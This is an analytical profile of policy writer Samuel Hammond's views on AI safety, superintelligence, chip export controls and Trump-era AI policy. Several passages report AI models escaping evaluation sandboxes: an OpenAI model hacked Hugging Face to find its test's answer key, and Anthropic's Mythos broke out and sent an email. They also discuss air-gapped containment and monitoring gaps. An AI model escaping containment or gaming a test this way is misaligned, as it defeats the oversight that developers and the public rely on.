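In 2023 Hammond wanted the government to do much more than collect disclosures. That May he argued in Politico Magazine that AI was an enormous threat that deserved an enormous response. He expanded on the article in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), where he proposed a joint venture that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to join. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee it.

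The government would build its own data centers around the country. The most secure would have no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"), so that a dangerous model could not escape. Others would let academic researchers study the insides of large models, or train models for the government's own use. Hammond suggested that independent alignment groups such as Redwood Research might help set the research priorities or even run the project.

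The companies and the government would sort research into levels of risk, as biology laboratories do. Companies could continue to work freely on nearly all existing products. To build a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4, a company would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept outside audits and keep the model's weights (its learned parameters) private. The largest training runs could take place only in the secure government centers.

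Hammond wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could yet afford, so that it could learn years in advance what was coming. He did not want to slow AI down. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, while the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, so he thought several billion dollars would pay for a useful preview. He preferred such a project to regulation because he expected established industries to capture any regulator and steer it toward matters like music royalties.

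Hammond admitted that the project might lead straight to an uncontrollable superintelligence, the danger it was meant to study. He argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, either everyone will die anyway or the project will produce solid grounds for a shutdown. That is a poor argument for going first, since a slower approach might leave time to solve alignment.

In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that a Manhattan Project approach to the AI race could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). They were criticizing a race to superintelligence, which Hammond's project was not meant to be. But a rival government would find it hard to tell the difference if the United States was secretly training the world's most powerful models.

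Events in 2026 strengthened the case for secure testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during an evaluation and had autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answer key. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), which FAI posted in August, Hammond writes that the agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone noticed. He says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot have also reported models breaking containment.

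*More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes a report that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system where it evaluated models. It also quotes Hammond's reaction, that the escape "shouldn't have happened, full stop". A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented the escape, which happened during a test. Hammond's 2023 plan did cover testing, but isolation is difficult. Fortune (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, told to break out of a sandbox with no internet connection, succeeded and sent an email. Hammond wanted stricter separation than a sandbox offers, but his project would also have held stronger models.

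The August essay reads like a change of view. In 2025 Hammond emphasized that the largest models had become much more controllable. He now compares the state of alignment to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. But he has not treated the escape as the worst case. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he distinguishes a misbehaving model from a true "rogue AI", which has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

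### Mowshowitz's probabilities

Mowshowitz agreed with 71 of the 95 theses, disagreed with 23 and could not decide on one. He noted that some of them are plain facts or say only that something "may" happen, and said he agreed with about 60 percent of the rest. He agreed most strongly with the theses on oversight and urged people to publicize several of them widely. His response shows that Hammond's program can satisfy someone very worried about AI, but Mowshowitz was already convinced of the risk.

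| Hammond's forecast in 2024 | Mowshowitz's probability |
|---|---|
| The past year's progress will prove the slowest for the foreseeable future | 85% (for the next five years) |
| The gap between closed and open models will grow | 75% |
| Within two years, many open-source advocates will accept that some frontier models are too dangerous to release openly | 25% |
| Passing human-level reasoning will take methods beyond predicting text | 75% |
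| Slow takeoffs eventually become hard (sudden) ones | 95% |

The low figure for open-source advocates reflects a disagreement about their motives. Hammond said the dispute over open models was mainly about Meta, then the largest American company giving its models away. Mowshowitz thought the advocates held deep philosophical views that they would not give up before a catastrophe actually happened.

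Hammond wrote that technological unemployment is possible only if market capitalism itself collapses. Mowshowitz thought it could happen without a collapse, because workers who lost a job to a machine in the past found another, but AI could take the second job too. This matters for Hammond's older work because the Danish model he admired supports people between jobs on the assumption that there will be new ones.

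### Open models and reinforcement learning

Early evidence went against the forecast about open models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Less direct evidence came in 2026, when Hammond's August list of developers whose models broke containment included Moonshot, which also releases open models. Behavior he associates with the frontier is therefore not confined to the leading American companies.

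Such quick imitation weakens his case for focusing oversight on a few American companies. He argued that the most dangerous models would at first be too expensive for anyone else to build, which makes frontier testing an early warning. If open models catch up within months, the warning is brief. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so an American disclosure rule might not apply to their developers.

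Hammond based his forecast about reasoning on how language models learn. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of human text. Hammond argued that a model approaches human-level intelligence as it gets better at this, but that surpassing it would require methods such as reinforcement learning or self-play, in which a model practices against copies of itself.

Mowshowitz objected that predicting everything people write requires at least the intelligence of the most capable writer. Human text also records the results of experiments and long calculations that nobody could have guessed, so predicting it perfectly might require more than human ability.

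The practical half of the forecast came true quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, a few months after the theses, and the other leading developers followed. Models have since made mathematical discoveries that eluded human experts. These results don't prove that reinforcement learning was necessary, since nobody has spent comparable sums pushing prediction alone to its limit. Hammond wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning can draw out reasoning abilities already latent in language data, which suggests a less sharp limit than he described in 2024.

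Hammond also thought people had been too quick to dismiss the dangers specific to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz put the probability of this at only about 40 percent. Hammond seems closer to the truth, since a model that attacks another company to find the answers to its own test is pursuing a score much as those warnings described.

### Superintelligence as a choice

In 2024 Hammond called building a unified superintelligence "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". He wrote that two or three American companies were driving the race and had considerable freedom to do otherwise. People could use advanced AI to cure diseases or solve fusion without building a unified superintelligence. He thought it would be dangerous even if alignment were easy, because whoever commanded an obedient superintelligence would have the means to defy the state. Mowshowitz agreed about the danger but thought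 superintelligence would be extremely difficult to avoid altogether.

Most of the apparent change since then comes from the looser definition that Hammond adopted in November 2026. The 2024 theses concern a single, unified system, so when he calls today's frontier models superintelligent, he is not saying that the system he warned about exists. In 2024 he had already said that many of the uses he now cites, such as contributions to science, were possible without a superintelligence.

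Some of the change is real, however. The 2026 announcement is about preparing policymakers for "true" superintelligence, and Hammond considers this preparation more urgent now that AI may automate its own research. The announcement does not repeat that companies could choose not to build superintelligence. The new vocabulary also makes the old warning harder to state. If superintelligence is already on sale, a proposal not to build it sounds too late or absurd, even though the unified system Hammond had in mind in 2024 may still be avoidable.

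### Whether the models are conscious

In the theses, Hammond wrote that consciousness might not exist in minds vastly larger than human ones. He also expected artificial minds to lower the moral status of humans more than they raised their own. Two years later, in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* (2026), he calls the case that frontier models have some form of subjective experience "quite strong", but insists that nobody knows.

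Hammond starts from the view that the brain is a learning machine. He argues that brains and artificial networks tend to arrive at similar internal representations because there are few efficient ways to compress the same data. He cites recordings from the exposed brains of epilepsy patients, which suggest that the brain and language models process language in partly similar ways. He then argues that consciousness has a function. According to attention schema theory, it is the brain's simplified model of its own attention, and Hammond thinks it helps people learn from their mistakes. He argues that pain also has a function, because a creature could learn to ignore a mere label marking something as bad. If training puts AI agents under similar pressures, they may develop something that serves the same function.

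Each step of the argument is weaker than the one before. Similar representations of language do not show that a model has the brain's system for monitoring attention. A model with such a system could still feel nothing, unless mental states consist entirely in what they do. Hammond accepts that view, known as functionalism, but many philosophers do not. His claim that people need consciousness to learn at all is also too strong. Mason and Lavery (2022), quoted in a note in a crosspost of the essay, report that spinal cords disconnected from the brain can learn responses that avoid shocks.

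The essay reverses only part of what Hammond wrote in 2024. He still thinks most kinds of AI are not conscious, and he can imagine one that is superhuman at particular skills and experiences nothing. His view of how to treat the models has changed more, and he now supports precautions such as letting them leave distressing conversations. His proposed Manhattan Project would have deliberately trained models to behave badly in order to study them. If those models could suffer, the experiments would need ethical limits that he did not consider in 2023.

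## China, Trump and Hammond's standing in two camps

Hammond wants the United States to supervise its AI companies and keep them ahead of China's. He explained the second aim most fully in *The Scramble for AI Computing Power*, a summer 2024 essay in American Affairs. He argues that the first country to automate most human work might see its productivity grow so fast that no other country could catch up.

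Hammond takes the idea partly from an investor pitch, leaked in 2023, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for later competitors to catch up. He distrusts what companies tell investors, but he thinks it is worth asking what would follow if the prediction were true. It has looked wrong so far for companies, since DeepSeek quickly caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model. Nobody has yet automated most work, so the claim about countries remains untested.

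Hammond also says AI could hurt the United States by lowering the price of its exports, such as higher education, financial services and research. Value would then move to whatever stayed scarce, which he expects to be computing power and the energy to run it.

### Chips and the agency that guards them

Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, 110 miles from the Chinese mainland. The United States restricted exports of the best chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with two models that fell just below the limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules a year later. Hammond called the new limit "essentially impossible to game". By then Nvidia had designed the H20, which has less computing power than the rules restrict but very fast memory, which makes it good at inference, the work of running a model after training.

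Hammond worried more about enforcement. He wrote that BIS managed its licenses with a giant Excel spreadsheet and had only recently hired its second Mandarin speaker. Modernizing the bureau would cost about $45 million a year for three years, while Congress had set aside $54 billion for chipmaking. In *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*, he and Grunewald urged Congress to increase the bureau's funding. Hammond was applying his general argument about state capacity to a single office, and he concluded that if America loses its lead, slow government will be to blame rather than slow technology. Part of the industry agrees about enforcement. O'Bagy, of the technology trade group TechNet, supports bills to strengthen BIS but warns against controls that burden legitimate users or give foreign buyers a reason to avoid American products.

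Hammond also drew attention to the "remote access loophole", which let Chinese companies use restricted chips by renting time in other countries' data centers. His evidence was that Nvidia's quarterly sales to Singapore had grown fivefold in a year, to $2.7 billion. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nvidia records sales by billing address and many customers pay through Singapore for chips that go elsewhere. The loophole was real, though. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced rules to close it. Hammond had asked Congress for a law in 2024, and the fix came more than two years later, from the executive branch. The announcement refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", using vocabulary that FAI had adopted two weeks earlier.

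For the longer term, Hammond wanted controls built into the chips. A chip might work fully only with a valid access key and internet address, so that the seller could trace it after resale. He cites as a precedent Nvidia's attempt to make some graphics cards worse at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That precedent is discouraging, because Nvidia accidentally released a driver that switched off the limit on one card in 2021, and by 2022 miners had software that removed it from others. Hammond acknowledges that tampering is a technical problem. A smuggler with thousands of chips would have more reason than a hobbyist to get around the controls.

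Hammond thinks the main risk of strict controls is that they could speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, which is also Nvidia's central objection. He replies that Beijing has pursued a domestic industry since at least 2000, and that even a modest delay could decide the outcome if AGI arrives this decade. His reply depends on short timelines, because if AGI takes much longer, China has time to build the industry that the controls encourage.

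### The dispute over the H20

In April 2025 the Trump administration reportedly shelved a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Hammond called this "a betrayal of Trump's own stated policy for American AI dominance", according to Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*. He reasoned that leadership in AI depends on algorithms, data, hardware and energy. He judged the United States and China roughly equal in algorithms and data, and China ahead in energy, which left hardware as America's remaining advantage. He warned that American leadership would "begin to evaporate" if the sales continued.

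According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview from the same month, Hammond also blamed tariffs. He accepted the goal of rebalancing trade but thought the tariff fight had left the Commerce Department too distracted to block $16 billion of H20 orders.

The policy then changed twice in four months. Within days of Hammond's criticism, Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer export the H20 to Chinese customers, Lim reported in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (2025). In July the government promised new licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025).

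Hammond and 19 others protested in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy advocacy group. They pointed out that the H20 is better at inference than the H100, which the government did restrict. They also argued that each H20 uses memory and production capacity that could go into chips for American companies. The second argument has since grown stronger. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chip production had become a binding constraint on new computing capacity.

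Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and Nvidia sold few, so Hammond's warning about the chip was never properly tested. Beijing's stance supports his view that China would seek independence whatever Washington did, but the large flow of chips he feared did not happen in 2025.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, though he still withheld the company's newer Blackwell chips. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available in China. An expert who spoke to Semafor expected large sales because export controls had kept Huawei's chips "lousy". Nvidia's spokesman told Semafor that the controls had only strengthened foreign competitors. Both could be partly right, since a protected market can help Huawei sell chips even while a lack of equipment keeps them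 inferior.

### Energy and the use of AI

Hammond is right that China builds power plants much faster than the United States, but his figures exaggerate the difference. He said in April 2025 that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of power generation in the previous year, while American production was flat. The Chinese number measures capacity, most of it solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum on average. American generation had been nearly flat for over a decade but grew by about 3 percent in 2024. TBPN Digest reports that he suggested spending $600 billion of tariff revenue on 200 small nuclear reactors. The plan would need tariffs to stay high for years, but he thought the best result would be mutual cuts to zero.

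He returned to the subject in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in American Affairs in May 2026. It mainly contrasts China, which regulates algorithms and subsidizes physical construction, with the United States, which mostly leaves software alone and obstructs construction. Chinese cities compete with vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. The poor mountain province of Guizhou has specialized in data centers, and one of its development zones put in 130 dedicated power lines for them. Hammond writes that permits and grid connections in America can take up to a decade.

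The same article shows how much the chip controls matter. Guizhou's data centers together have the computing power of about 47,000 H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at one site in Memphis.

Hammond has revised his view of the AI race with China. He now calls the American focus on AGI "incomplete", because a superintelligence that sits idle in a data center does little for prosperity. Beijing's AI Plus plan, published in 2025, aims to have AI in use across 90 percent of six key areas by 2030 and does not mention the United States. Hammond thinks China's strength in manufacturing could eventually offset an American lead in models.

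This is more realistic than his 2024 essay, but it weakens the case for a decisive advantage. If the benefits depend on factories, power lines and years of adoption, the country that reaches AGI second has time to catch up. By Hammond's looser definition, American companies had built superintelligence by November 2026, and China was still competing.

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, disputes how much of this Beijing directs. It argues that market competition drives Chinese AI as much as the state does, through price wars that destroy profits across the industry. Hammond's article lends this some support. He reports that Xi Jinping complained in 2025 about every province chasing AI and electric vehicles, and that the provinces with useful specialties found them without instructions from Beijing. If the American government copied China's subsidies, it might also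 reproduce the waste.

### The EA Case for Trump 2024

Hammond drew on his beliefs about China in "The EA Case for Trump 2024", an essay he wrote during the election campaign. He argued that effective altruists, who mostly favored the Democrats, should prefer Trump to Kamala Harris. Much of the essay is about other policies. Hammond expected Trump to be better for new drugs and business investment, and he attacked Harris's support for rent control. But he wrote that AI could matter more than all of these, because AGI might arrive during the next president's term. He wanted the United States to build it first if doing so gave a country even a modest chance of a decisive advantage.

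Hammond then considered which party would handle AGI better. He relied on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democrats as a coalition of social groups and the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement. He expected Democratic interest groups to steer AI policy toward bias and discrimination, and to resist the government reforms he thinks AI requires. In 2024 the dangers of AGI were still mostly theoretical, so he thought a party that acts on ideas would respond to them sooner.

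His precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's program to develop Covid vaccines quickly. According to Hammond, no lobby had asked for a policy on vaccine preparedness. White House economists had reported in September 2019, before the pandemic, that producing vaccines faster would prevent more infections than making them more effective. The example shows that ideas can shape a Republican administration, but it is less useful as a guide to AI safety. Warp Speed paid companies to make something the public wanted during a visible emergency, whereas safety rules impose burdens on companies before an emergency.

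Hammond also cited his time on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a new Republican administration. He reported that its members took AGI and its risks seriously, though readers could not check this. Trump publicly disowned the project during the campaign, but several contributors later joined his administration.

Effective altruists objected that the essay left out much of what they care about. It did not discuss factory farming or PEPFAR, the American program against HIV abroad. One critic said Trump had reduced PEPFAR's funding. Omitting PEPFAR looks worse in hindsight because the administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, which disrupted the program, and later closed USAID, the agency that delivered much of it. Another early objection was that Trump's promised universal 10 percent tariff could outweigh the gains from better tax policy.

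In the objection that bears most directly on AI, a critic compared Hammond's reasoning about racing to building a doomsday machine because an enemy might build one first, and feared that governments in both countries would adopt it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the related charge that technology companies use fear of China to win policies they already want. Hammond's position is not simply the industry's, since the export controls he supports cost Nvidia a great deal of money. But they help American AI developers, some of which have supported FAI.

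Hammond can partly answer the critic by arguing that chip controls could lengthen the American lead and leave more room for caution. But a lead makes the country safer only if someone is willing to use it to slow down, and he argued for the controls mainly as a way to win.

### The administration's record

In early 2025, *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* compared Hammond's essay with two others. Its author thought Hammond's arguments were not very specific, but wrote that he "did get his China focus with regard to AI". Hammond had argued that AI safety did not divide the parties, citing a poll in which 64 percent of Republican voters supported Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order anyway. The author thought all three writers had attributed too much to the Republican Party's habits and too little to Trump himself.

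Hammond admitted that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", meaning that events had been among the worse outcomes he had thought possible. He added that his official position was still "too soon to tell".

Safety policy mostly went against Hammond for another year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The administration changed course in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a shift from dismissing safety to something like a mild panic, with the renamed center now due to review new models. The Week's *AI*, a roundup of opinion on the change, calls the new plan more stringent than Biden's. In October Trump put Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott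 Bessent on his Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Hammond's report that people around Trump took AGI seriously therefore looks more credible than it did in 2025. The timing still counts against his theory. He expected Republicans to act while the danger was theoretical, but the administration moved only after new models proved able to find serious security flaws in widely used software.

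The administration's record on chips fits the theory less well. The Wire China (2025) reported that export controls had become leverage in trade talks, and that the government had lifted its H20 ban as part of a deal. Whether Nvidia's lobbying or the need for rare earths mattered more, the administration was trading away a policy that Hammond thought followed from its own ideology. He had expected that kind of bargaining from Democrats.

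By 2026 he was asking Congress to limit the administration's freedom to make such deals. Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) is a letter of August 27 that Hammond signed with Chris Griswold of American Compass and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm. They asked House Republican leaders to put three bills into the annual defense act:

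- The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would write existing restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, and allow other sales only if they did not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require technology that verifies a chip's location, a simpler version of the controls Hammond described in 2024.
- The **MATCH Act** would bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones.

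All three had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by large majorities, the second by 42 votes to none. The signatories cited reports that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. This evidence supports the case for better enforcement, but it also suggests that Hammond had trusted the controls themselves too much.

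The argument then broke out inside the administration. In November, after Huang's sudden fall, Bessent accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, according to PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) said that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Hammond had said much the same about the H20 a year and a half earlier.

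Hammond does not seem to have given a firmer public verdict on Trump than "too soon to tell." The August letter quotes the administration's AI Action Plan in support of the bills and does not name the president as the obstacle. His November announcement of FAI's renamed program does not assess the administration either. He has judged particular decisions much more clearly. TBPN Digest reports that in 2025 he called the failure to enforce the TikTok ban the most plainly unlawful thing the administration had done.

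### Among AI safety researchers

Hammond is a mentor at MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced ones. His listed subjects include forecasting and "structural risk", which means harm from how AI changes society rather than from one faulty system. His role shows that the organizers consider his work useful to people entering the field, though they may not share his politics.

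Nathan Labenz endorsed Hammond more personally. Introducing him on *AI Under Trump?*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz called him a thinker he "generally very much" respected and said he agreed with most of the Ninety-five Theses, as did Mowshowitz. Labenz had invited Hammond to make the case for voting for Trump and wanted to give it an honest hearing. Hammond's work with Grunewald, whose institute studies risks from advanced AI, is further evidence that safety researchers treat him as a colleague.

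Hammond's disagreement with effective altruism is mostly philosophical. He calls himself a kind of rationalist and says he agrees with effective altruists on several important policies. He thinks utilitarianism is incomplete because, as the philosopher Charles Taylor argued, human goods are too diverse to reduce to one measure. He follows Robert Brandom in thinking that moral theories grow out of social practices, and that obligations bind people through relationships in which they recognize one another. On this view, people can owe more to their family, profession or country than to strangers.

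Hammond still accepts utilitarian reasoning for public policy, which may affect millions of people, but he thinks personal duty and virtue should guide everyday life. This division explains how he could argue for Trump on the basis of total welfare and set aside the candidate's character, which he said mattered only indirectly. Critics replied that a president's character affects how he behaves in a crisis and whether other governments can trust him. This objection is also about consequences, so Hammond has no utilitarian reason to ignore it.

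### On the right

Hammond has institutional ties to the right. He worked on Project 2025, and his partners on the August letter came from Heritage Action and American Compass. Signers of the 2025 letter on the H20 included American Compass founder Oren Cass, *American Affairs* editor Julius Krein, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Brad Carson signed for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Chip controls are therefore a practical point of agreement between Hammond's two audiences.

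But most of these allies are economic nationalists or security specialists, not technology founders and investors. Hammond has been a guest on TBPN, a talk show popular with founders, but it is hard to find leading figures of the technology right publicly praising or criticizing him by name. Their views on policy give a rough idea of where he stands with them. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance, and Hammond also considers that a major danger. But Andreessen made the point in an essay against AI safety regulation, and The Week lists him among those who protested when the Biden administration worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on voluntary testing, whereas Hammond would make tests of the largest models compulsory.
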